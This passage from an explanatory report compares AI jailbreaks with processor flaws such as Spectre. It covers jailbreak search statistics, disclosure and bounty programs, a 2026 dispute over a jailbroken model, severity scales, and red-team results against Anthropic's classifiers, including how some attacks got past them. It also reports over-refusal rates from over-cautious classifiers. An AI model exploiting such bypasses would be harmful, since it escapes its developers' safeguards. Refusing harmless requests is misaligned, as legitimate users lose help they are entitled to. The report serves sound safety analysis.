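or about 9%, however many attempts the attacker had planned. But with ten accounts, one after another, the chance rises to about 61%. Bans therefore help most when new accounts are hard to get, for example because the company checks identities or recognizes the same person returning. They do nothing for an open-weight model, which an attacker can run privately.

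The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. If an attacker sends 1,000 prompts in groups of ten near-copies, and each group succeeds or fails together, there are only 100 independent attempts, and the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to about 10%. In the extreme case, where one technique in a thousand always works and the others never do, an attacker who repeats a single randomly chosen technique 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success.

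But correlation makes a universal jailbreak dangerous, because success on one request makes success on the next much more likely. The formula also keeps *p* fixed, so it leaves out attackers who raise *p* by learning from each refusal. FAR.AI's expert-guided results show how much the choice of attacks can matter even when the attacker doesn't learn during the test.

### What an unsuccessful search can establish

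The same formula gives an upper limit on *p* when a search finds nothing. If *p* were 0.003, 1,000 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below roughly 0.003. Statisticians call this limit, 3 divided by the number of attempts, the rule of three.

Timm and colleagues used this rule to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for models on which they found none. The detailed estimate is $14,200 for every domain of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on Grok and Gemini. Because the figure is the same in all these cases, it seems to reflect how much FAR.AI searched more than how strong each model's safeguards are. It is also a limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

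If just under 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations worked, there would still be about 300,000 working jailbreaks. The 0.3% limit also applies only to the collection of attacks from which the researchers drew their sample. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13, days after OpenAI had published UK AISI's finding of universal jailbreaks in every round. These results are compatible because UK AISI's experts could adapt their attacks and had inside information, and OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks they reported.

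The rule of three can also be misleading when applied to Anthropic's bounty. Testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, so the rule suggests that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average. That estimate holds only if all the hours were equally productive and later testers worked in the same way. UK AISI's early progress on the same model is a reason to doubt the estimate.

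A failed search for jailbreaks is most useful for comparing models under the same conditions or for testing one model before and after a patch. It can show that a specific set of attacks no longer works, and that people with certain skills, access and time did not find another. The evidence is stronger if the search included adaptive attacks, but it still can't show that no jailbreak exists.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated attacks to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best universal jailbreak it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after further mitigations. Four private testing organizations also tested the model for more than a month. OpenAI addressed everything they found before release, but UK AISI still expects to find more.

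## How flaws are reported, rated and repaired

UK AISI and FAR.AI have contacts at the companies whose models they break. Anyone else who discovers a flaw has to find someone who will take the report, agree on how serious the flaw is, and repair it. Chip makers and security researchers had worked out most of the procedures for this before Spectre. AI companies were still working them out in 2026, when a leading model went offline for nearly three weeks because of a disagreement about one jailbreak.

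### A processor flaw, from report to patch

Researchers who find a processor flaw normally tell the manufacturer in private and agree on a date for making it public. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure and the period of secrecy an embargo. When a flaw affects several companies, a neutral body can pass the report to all of them. The best-known one, CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the system as a hard-won compromise. The company gets a few months to repair the flaw, but it can't keep the finding secret forever.

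Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and ARM on June 1, 2017. The companies planned to announce it on January 9, 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux kernel and began to guess the reason, so the news came out on January 3. The first operating-system patches arrived that week, but microcode updates took longer. Intel's first microcode update against variant 2 made some computers restart unexpectedly, and on January 22 the company told customers to stop installing it.

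Most such flaws also get a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalog run by the American nonprofit MITRE. Spectre variant 1 is CVE-2017-5753, variant 2 is CVE-2017-5715, and Meltdown is CVE-2017-5754. Chip makers and operating-system developers use the same numbers, so a computer's owner can check whether an update deals with a particular flaw. Spectre as a whole has no number, and later ways of exploiting variant 2 got their own numbers.

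Many entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether the victim has to do anything, and what damage it can do. The US government's vulnerability database rates Meltdown and both Spectre variants 5.6, or medium, because an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, the attack is difficult, and it only reads data. The score doesn't reflect the billions of affected devices or how hard the cause would be to remove.

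Finally, the manufacturer publishes an advisory. AMD published one on August 6, 2026 about TONTOU, the interrupt attack on its return defenses. In it, AMD thanks Daniël Trujillo of MIT for coordinated disclosure and mentions demonstrations on Zen 1 and Zen 2 chips. But the advisory has no CVE number, severity score or date for the original report, so the public record is incomplete even for processors.

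### Where a jailbreak report can go

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, a research training program, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. The table combines their findings with the two companies' own policies.

| Developer | Route | Terms for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private biology bounty | Application and confidentiality agreement; up to $50,000 |
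| OpenAI | Public safety bounty | Out of scope |
| Anthropic | Private bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Admission and confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Open program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No confidentiality agreement and no payment |
| Anthropic | Public security bounty | Out of scope, but the policy gives an email address for them |
| Google | Feedback button and legal form inside the product | No promise of action |
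| SpaceXAI | Email address | No published commitments that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention |
| Meta | Vulnerability reporting | Out of scope |

The private bounties have strict confidentiality terms. The confidentiality agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic's private program forbids testers to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has repaired them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether a tester who has signed such an agreement may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each organization. Project Zero told three chip makers about Spectre at the same time.

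Researchers who report ordinary security flaws get better terms. Anthropic promises to acknowledge their reports within three business days, not to sue people who follow its rules in good faith, and never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. It also supports their right to publish once they and the company agree on the timing.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that someone outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction. This slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, which gives an email address for reports. But it is unclear whether the promise not to sue covers people who use it, since jailbreaks are outside the program and testing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules.

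The companies' reasons for excluding jailbreaks bear on whether jailbreaks can be patched. When OpenAI (2026) opened its public safety bounty in March, it accepted prompt injections that work at least half the time but excluded jailbreaks. It said it might also reward other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Unlike a missing permission check, a jailbreak often has no obvious repair of that kind. Google has said that repairing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines and that disclosure programs are therefore the wrong tool.

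Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with Google because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The *Rapid Response* experiment described earlier partly supports them, though it did not include adaptive attacks. A developer can therefore do something useful with a report within days, even if Google is right about the underlying problem.

Developers also decide for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is, often by unpublished criteria. Gleave's organization tests models for many developers before release. In its experience, they listen but dispute the severity, set their own deadlines, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages replies, since a written record of a known flaw could help somebody who later sues. They offer no direct evidence that this has happened with a jailbreak report.

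When a developer repairs a jailbreak, the public may never learn of it, or may learn of it only from a few lines in a system card, as with the jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6. Customers have no widely used catalog where they can look up such a jailbreak, see which versions it affected, and check whether a later version blocks it.

Some secrecy about jailbreaks makes sense because anyone can copy a published one and try it on several companies' models, whereas adapting a processor exploit takes a specialist. People also appear to be using jailbreaks already. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Russian cybercriminals have used them and that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. There is no comparable public evidence of Spectre being used in attacks.

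The proposal would keep the prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. In the longer run, an independent body like CERT/CC would receive the reports, grade them, and publish how long repairs take. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, though it will help only if the developers respond.

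### The Fable 5 dispute

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. It lifted the cyber safeguards on Claude Mythos 5, the version for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Claude Fable 5, the version for everyone else, had classifiers that routed most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had deliberately made these classifiers too cautious, and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also began keeping all traffic on such models for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks. At the release, it said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them on a large scale.

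Within three days, US officials learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify software vulnerabilities. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that several other companies had jailbroken the model. By its account, the Commerce Department intervened when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

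At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models, wherever they were. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. CNAS calls the directive the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

Anthropic and the government described the jailbreak very differently. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone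 would essentially force leading developers to stop releasing new models.

The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS still considered the severity contested on June 26. That day, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some American organizations, and OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

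The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, cooperate on future releases, and tell the government about malicious activity.

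Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account of what Amazon had found. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's June 12 statement had not mentioned that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested at least eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

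If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic was testing its own product during a dispute with the government, and it compared only the outputs in the Amazon report. That comparison is weak evidence of what the same technique might have obtained from Fable 5 on a harder target. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgment covers the safeguards as a whole, and it was reported by the company that built them.

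Anthropic fixed the reported jailbreak by training a better classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The fix is a blocked instance, the first of the four outcomes set out earlier. Anthropic published no figure for variations on the technique, and it expects people to find more jailbreaks.

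The episode had little in common with the Spectre embargo. Intel, AMD and ARM had seven months to work on a flaw that their engineers could reproduce and whose severity they broadly accepted. Anthropic had at most three days, and there was no neutral coordinator or agreed measure of severity.

CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for such cases. The two would reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it and its variants on other companies' models, rate its severity, and decide what to make public. In June, Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, was the source of the published tests on other companies' models.

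### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its program for cyber defenders, to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), scores a jailbreak on four axes. The Resilient Cyber article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as modeled on CVSS.

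| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work much faster, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

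The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical". Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A basic CVSS score, by contrast, does not fall as attackers' other tools improve.

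Based on Anthropic's own findings, Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score at or near zero for capability gain. A jailbreak that led the government to shut off a model could therefore count as merely informational. Anthropic was a party to that dispute and wrote this draft, and its case was strongest on capability gain, the axis that can override all the others. Still, the axis is not unreasonable. Before Anthropic published its proposal, CNAS also wanted to rate how dangerous the unlocked material is and whether people could already get it elsewhere.

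CNAS would rate whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long conversations and lengthy agent tasks, which the CJS draft does not score separately. CNAS would have the government do the rating, while Anthropic proposes to use its scale to calibrate its own responses. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

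Reviewers can raise a score when no mitigation is likely soon because the jailbreak exploits "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". Anthropic thus allows that some jailbreaks may be much harder to repair than the one Amazon found. Spectre was also hard to repair from the start, but its score of 5.6 did not reflect that.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to CVSS and reports that it considers the capability gained, the scope, and how easily an attacker can deploy the jailbreak. A shared scale would make disputes like the one in June easier to settle, but people would still have to agree on the facts that go into the score, which the two sides in June did not.

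### Unanswered reports about Grok

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, develops Grok and asks people to report problems with the model by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company a universal jailbreak with screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

A second case became public on August 21, 2026, when *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) covered a jailbreak affecting both models. Researchers had reportedly disclosed the Grok flaw in June, and it was reportedly still open at publication. Grok and Gemini were also the two models whose safeguards failed in FAR.AI's July tests, summarized in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

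Two months is short compared with Spectre's seven-month embargo, but the researchers in that case knew that the chip makers were preparing patches. A researcher who gets no answer can't tell whether the company is working on a repair, has already made one quietly, or never read the report. Publishing the flaw may then be the only way to get a response, even though attackers can read about it too.

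### Who has to install a repair

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can repair it for everyone at once. When Fable 5 came back on July 1, its users had the new classifier without installing anything. Repairs can arrive slightly later where other companies resell access. Anthropic could promise only to restore Fable 5 "as quickly as possible" on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers can't decline an update or test it first, so they get any new false alarms along with the protection.

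A processor patch depends on more parties. The chip maker writes new microcode or recommends a change to the operating system. The computer's manufacturer or the operating system's developer then has to distribute it, and the owner has to install it and usually restart the machine. AMD responded to TONTOU with a kernel patch, which protects only machines whose owners update Linux, and a redesigned chip helps only people who buy it.

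With an open-weight model, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the old one, and anyone with a copy can run it without filters. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* raised this concern in October 2026. A government order could stop a company from offering new downloads, but it would not remove existing copies. The June directive, by contrast, worked within hours because people could use Fable 5 only through services that Anthropic could switch off.

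A model with released weights therefore resembles a chip already sold more closely than a hosted model does. The maker can't change either the released model or the chip without the cooperation of the people who have it, and old versions stay in use for years. For example, the TONTOU exploit of 2026 ran on Zen 2, a design that AMD first sold in 2019.

Fixing a jailbreak is most like fixing a processor flaw when a business runs an open-weight chatbot for its customers. The business wants to prevent misuse, so it has a reason to install a safer version or add a filter, much as a server's owner has a reason to install a Spectre patch. But it may be slow to do so, or never hear that a safer version exists.

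Released model weights are harder to repair than a chip already sold when the person who holds the copy wants the answers the model was trained to refuse. The owner of a computer is normally the victim of a Spectre attack and benefits from the patch, but someone who downloads a model to get help with a weapon has good reason to refuse a patch and can undo one by fine-tuning.

A developer can replace a vulnerable hosted model for all its users in a day, which no chip maker can do with processors. But as the version histories showed, the replacement is sometimes vulnerable to old jailbreaks.

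## What stronger fixes cost in speed and usefulness

Both kinds of flaw could be eliminated completely: a processor that never executed instructions speculatively would have no mispredictions for an attacker to exploit, and a model that refused every request would give no harmful answers. Chip makers and AI developers reject these fixes because they would lose too much speed or usefulness. Researchers have measured the losses from many less drastic defenses, and the results help show whether the flaws persist because no fix exists or because the fixes sacrifice too much speed or usefulness.

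### The default patches on processors

In *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, Behrens (2022) measured how much Linux's default patches slowed five Intel and three AMD processor designs from 2014 to 2021. Behrens ran each test with all the patches on, then turned them off one at a time to see how much each contributed to the slowdown. The tests covered different security boundaries, such as the one between a program and the kernel, because most patches do extra work whenever the processor crosses one.

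| Work the computer was doing | Slowdown from the patches |
|---|---|
| Frequent requests to the operating system | Over 30% on older Intel chips, under 3% on the newest |
| Running JavaScript in Firefox | 15% to 25% on old and new chips alike |
| Operating-system requests inside a virtual machine, with the host patched | No more than 3% |
| Long calculations inside one program | Usually within 0.5% of zero |

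The slowdown that patches cause in operating-system work fell about tenfold, mainly because newer chips do not need the patches that slow work the most. KAISER, the software patch for Meltdown, makes the processor switch memory maps every time a program enters or leaves the kernel, and redesigned chips can skip the switch.

The slowdown from protecting JavaScript did not shrink on newer chips, because even the newest still had the flaws involved. Firefox's defenses against variant 1 caused about half of the slowdown. Speculative Store Bypass Disable (SSBD), a processor setting that turns off the guess that variant 4 exploits, also contributed. Intel has reserved a signal to show that a future chip no longer needs SSBD, but Behrens knew of no chip that used it.

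These measurements date from January 2022, before the patches for Branch History Injection, Retbleed and the attacks that followed. The slowdown on a fully patched machine today may therefore be greater than 3%.

The default patches also leave out some protection because it would slow programs down. Linux normally applies SSBD only to programs that request it. Until version 5.16, released in January 2022, it also switched SSBD on automatically for Firefox and other programs that used a common sandboxing feature. Hyperthreading lets one core run two threads at once. Linux leaves it on by default, even though full protection against data sampling on some older Intel chips requires turning it off.

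A defense against a related attack, Load Value Injection, slowed one server by an average of 20% across more than 50 tests (Larabel, 2020, *Looking At The LVI Mitigation Impact On Intel Cascade Lake Refresh*). Intel considered the attack mostly hypothetical, and the defense was off by default in the compiler that offered it. Slowdowns under default settings are therefore low partly because vendors have accepted some risks.

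### Protecting whole programs

Thorough protection slows processors much more. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, a survey by Allison Randal of the University of Cambridge, collects measurements of countermeasures from 2018 to 2023.

| Defense | Main target | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation barriers used throughout a program | Variant 1 | Up to 440% |
| Retpoline used throughout a program | Variant 2 | 152% |
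| Prediction barrier (IBPB) | Variant 2 | 24% to 53% |
| Separate predictions for threads sharing a core | Variant 2 | About 50% |
| Speculative load hardening, original version | Variant 1 | 36% |
| Speculative load hardening, two stronger versions | Variant 1 | 127% and 165% |
| SSBD | Variant 4 | 8% in 2018, 34% in 2022 |

A slowdown of 152% means a program takes about two and a half times as long. The measurements come from different programs and chips, so small differences between rows mean little. Davoli and colleagues, for example, report slowdowns of about 300% for barriers throughout a standard set of test programs and 150% for the extended form of load hardening.

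The slowdown from load hardening grew over time because researchers had to extend the defense. The measured slowdown from SSBD also grew, possibly because newer chips implement it more completely than the first microcode updates could.

Randal found that newly proposed defenses were becoming faster and covering more variants, but that vendors mostly kept using older ones. Randal also criticizes *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, 2022), the conference version of Behrens's measurements, for evaluating only a subset of mitigations that cannot stop every variant. This is a good reason not to treat 3% as the slowdown from a full Spectre fix, but the subset was the right choice for Behrens's goal of measuring what users actually run.

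According to Randal, only eliminating speculation would stop every variant. People often dismiss this as too slow without measuring it, but in the few papers that did measure it, the slowdown was comparable to that of other mitigations. However, many of those mitigations are also too slow for vendors to use everywhere.

Cloud companies have the same problem when they run different customers' virtual machines on one computer. According to *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a summary of a 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference talk, complete protection against several of these attacks would require flushing several internal buffers very often and halting neighboring cores. The speakers considered the resulting slowdown unacceptable in realistic use.

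### Processors that restrict what speculation can reveal

Hardware researchers have looked for a compromise in which the processor keeps guessing but holds back any data that a wrong guess might expose. In *ShadowBinding*, Kvalsvik and Själander (2025) built two leading designs of this kind in enough detail to estimate how much they would slow a real processor.

In Speculative Taint Tracking (STT), the processor marks any value it loads while speculating, along with everything it calculates from that value. Ordinary arithmetic can use marked values, but instructions whose effects an attacker could observe can't use them until the processor confirms its guess. In Non-Speculative Data Access (NDA), which is simpler, the processor may fetch a value early but doesn't pass it to any other instruction until the load is no longer speculative.

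Earlier studies, mostly using software simulators, had estimated that such designs would complete 8.4% to 10.7% fewer instructions per clock cycle. Kvalsvik and Själander added them to BOOM, an open-source RISC-V processor, and found larger losses on its fastest configuration. Two versions of STT lost 18.1% and 15.5%, and NDA lost 26.4%.

A processor's speed also depends on how many cycles it completes per second:

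performance = instructions per cycle × cycles per second

The first version of STT needed a long chain of comparisons within a single cycle, which slowed the clock. It lost 34.5% of performance overall, while a version that avoided this chain lost 26.8%. NDA lost 21.5%, apparently because its simpler circuits allowed a faster clock. A simulator that measured only instructions per cycle would have ranked NDA last.

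The losses grew as the processor became faster. The researchers estimated losses of 34% to 47% on a recent Intel core, assuming the trend continued at half its measured rate. The exact figures are doubtful because they are extrapolated a long way from a much slower academic processor. The designs the researchers tested also covered only speculation about branches and about whether a read depends on an earlier write.

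Davoli and colleagues propose a defense that slows programs much less, for cases where the secrets are easy to identify. Their new instruction, dfence, delays the use of a single value until the processor has resolved the guesses that could affect it. It covers variants 1 and 4 and slowed cryptographic programs by less than 1% on average on a prototype RISC-V chip. In the same tests, SSBD alone slowed programs by up to 56%.

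However, dfence needs new chips, and the tested method also needs programmers to label the secrets in their code. It doesn't cover variant 2 or attacks on returns, which need other defenses. Keeping the slowdown small depends on knowing which data to protect, which is fairly easy in a short encryption routine but hard in an operating system or a browser.

### Who pays for safer hardware

*A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2020) argues that hardware flaws persist because nobody wants to pay for the fixes. A safer chip may be slower or larger, or use more power. A company that sells one can lose customers to a competitor with faster chips, and customers cannot easily see the extra security. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows.

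Hastings and Sethumadhavan want vendors, users, authorities and attackers to share the burden. Vendors would build safer products, users would install patches, authorities would set and enforce rules, and good defenses would make attacks expensive. They use Rowhammer, a flaw in memory chips, to show how the burden can fall on one group. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory can change data in nearby rows. Users could refresh the memory more often, but in the worst case they would need to do so seven times as often, which would slow the computer and use more energy.

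Either memory chip makers or the makers of the controllers that operate the chips could have fixed Rowhammer, so each had a reason to leave it to the other. JEDEC, the trade body that sets memory standards, included an optional defense in a 2014 standard. Attackers could still get around it, but the case shows that an industry body can make competitors share a burden that none would accept alone.

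This helps explain why a vendor might not sell a chip that is safer against Spectre but 20% slower. But Hastings and Sethumadhavan go too far in saying that technical solutions are not the problem. Sharing the burden of a slow design does not make it faster, and *ShadowBinding* suggests that the slowdown is larger than people thought in 2020. Buyers may also be reasonable to prefer faster chips, given the lack of public evidence that criminals use Spectre.

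Developers pay for the extra computing needed to prevent jailbreaks, and honest users put up with mistaken refusals, but the people a successful jailbreak might harm are often neither. Someone who accepts a slower computer to stop Spectre is protecting their own secrets, whereas a chatbot's customers may gain little from its safeguards. Governments therefore have more reason to intervene, as the US government did in the dispute over Fable 5.

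### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that Anthropic built against universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The defense adds classifiers around the model instead of making the model itself refuse more reliably.

The developers start with a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers in each category. The developers then translate and reword these examples, combine them with known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks. They also add a large amount of harmless material. If the rules change, they can generate new examples and retrain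 the classifiers.

One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the model's answer as the model generates it. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and stops the answer if that likelihood is too high. The user can therefore start reading immediately instead of waiting for the whole answer to be checked.

Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty on HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. It gave them ten forbidden questions, described how the system worked, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten. An answer counted if an automated grader found that it had at least half as much relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards. For most of the program, participants could revise a submission once after learning which answers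 had passed.

Anthropic estimates from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on this, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports. Nine answered more than six of the ten questions, and none answered all ten. When the grader required as much detail as a model without safeguards would give, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

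One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it exploited a bug in the software around the classifiers. That software released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had detected harm. As with Intel's faulty prediction barrier, a bug could make the defense fail even if its design was sound.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which made it far too cautious to sell. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and different thresholds. With rules about chemical weapons only, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The refusal figure is based on only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. With the wider set of rules used in the bounty, the improved method refused about 1.74%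 of traffic.

On a set of machine-generated jailbreaks that included techniques missing from the training data, the chemical-weapons version blocked 95%, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The evidence for this version came only from that automated test, because the bounty participants had never attacked it. Their thousands of hours of testing showed the strength of the prototype, which sacrificed more speed and usefulness.

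### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people try to break a version with low computing overhead. The testers found four jailbreaks that got the guarded model to answer all eight questions in the new test with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours each to find. They exploited the output classifier's inability to see the user's request.

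These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two similar attacks to graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49.0% with the other. An attack that gets past a classifier may therefore produce worse answers, but the large difference between these two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

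The team then replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each part of the answer together with the request. This made successful attacks rarer but increased the computation needed for the safeguards by half. To reduce that computation, the researchers added a smaller classifier that checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one, which made the final decision. Many false alarms from the smaller classifier were acceptable because it never refused a request by itself.

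The final version uses a linear probe for this first check. The probe multiplies numbers from the model's internal activity by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for harm. The model has already calculated those numbers, so the probe requires almost no extra computation. In the paper's example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

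The system averages the probe's scores over neighboring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. If the average is still high, the system calls a larger classifier and combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the combination works better than either alone.

The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

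| System | Computing cost, oldest system = 100 | High-risk attacks found | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 380 |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | None in the bounty | 360 |
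| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | None | 500 |

The final system uses about 3.5% as much compute as the oldest one in the table. If the oldest system added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, as the 2025 version did, the final one would add less than 1%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours.

The final system uses much less computation and shows no sign of being weaker, but the results do not establish that it is stronger. If its true rate of high-risk attacks equaled the two-classifier system's, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one such attack in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, and the questions and rewards also changed during the testing.

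Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system. They report no such jailbreaks for the final version.

### Refusals per million harmless requests

A small over-refusal rate can still affect many people. The number of harmless requests that a system refuses is

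harmless requests × over-refusal rate

so at a rate of 0.05%, a million harmless requests produce 1,000,000 × 0.0005 = 500 mistaken refusals. At 0.38% there would be 3,800, at 1.74% there would be 17,400, and at the prototype's 44% there would be 440,000. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% covers all refusals on real traffic from December 2025, some of which were presumably correct, so 500 is probably a little too high. Anthropic ran the system in the background during that month and recorded what it would have blocked.

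Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. In their own measurements, the older system refused 0.073% of traffic, so the final system reduced refusals by about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two systems before it but used much less compute than either.

The average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are mistakenly refused. Suppose 1% of a million harmless requests concern chemistry or biology, and all 500 mistaken refusals are among them. Then 500 of those 10,000 requests, or 5%, would be refused, and none of the others would be. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers added more refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than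 separate classifiers did.

How much a safeguard interferes with legitimate use also depends on the subject it covers. Few people ask a chatbot about anything close to nerve agents, but many programmers ask it to find bugs, which is also how an attacker starts. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which also covered hacking, intervened in up to 5% of sessions at launch. A developer who sees a rate of 0.05% on a narrow subject should not expect the same for cybersecurity.

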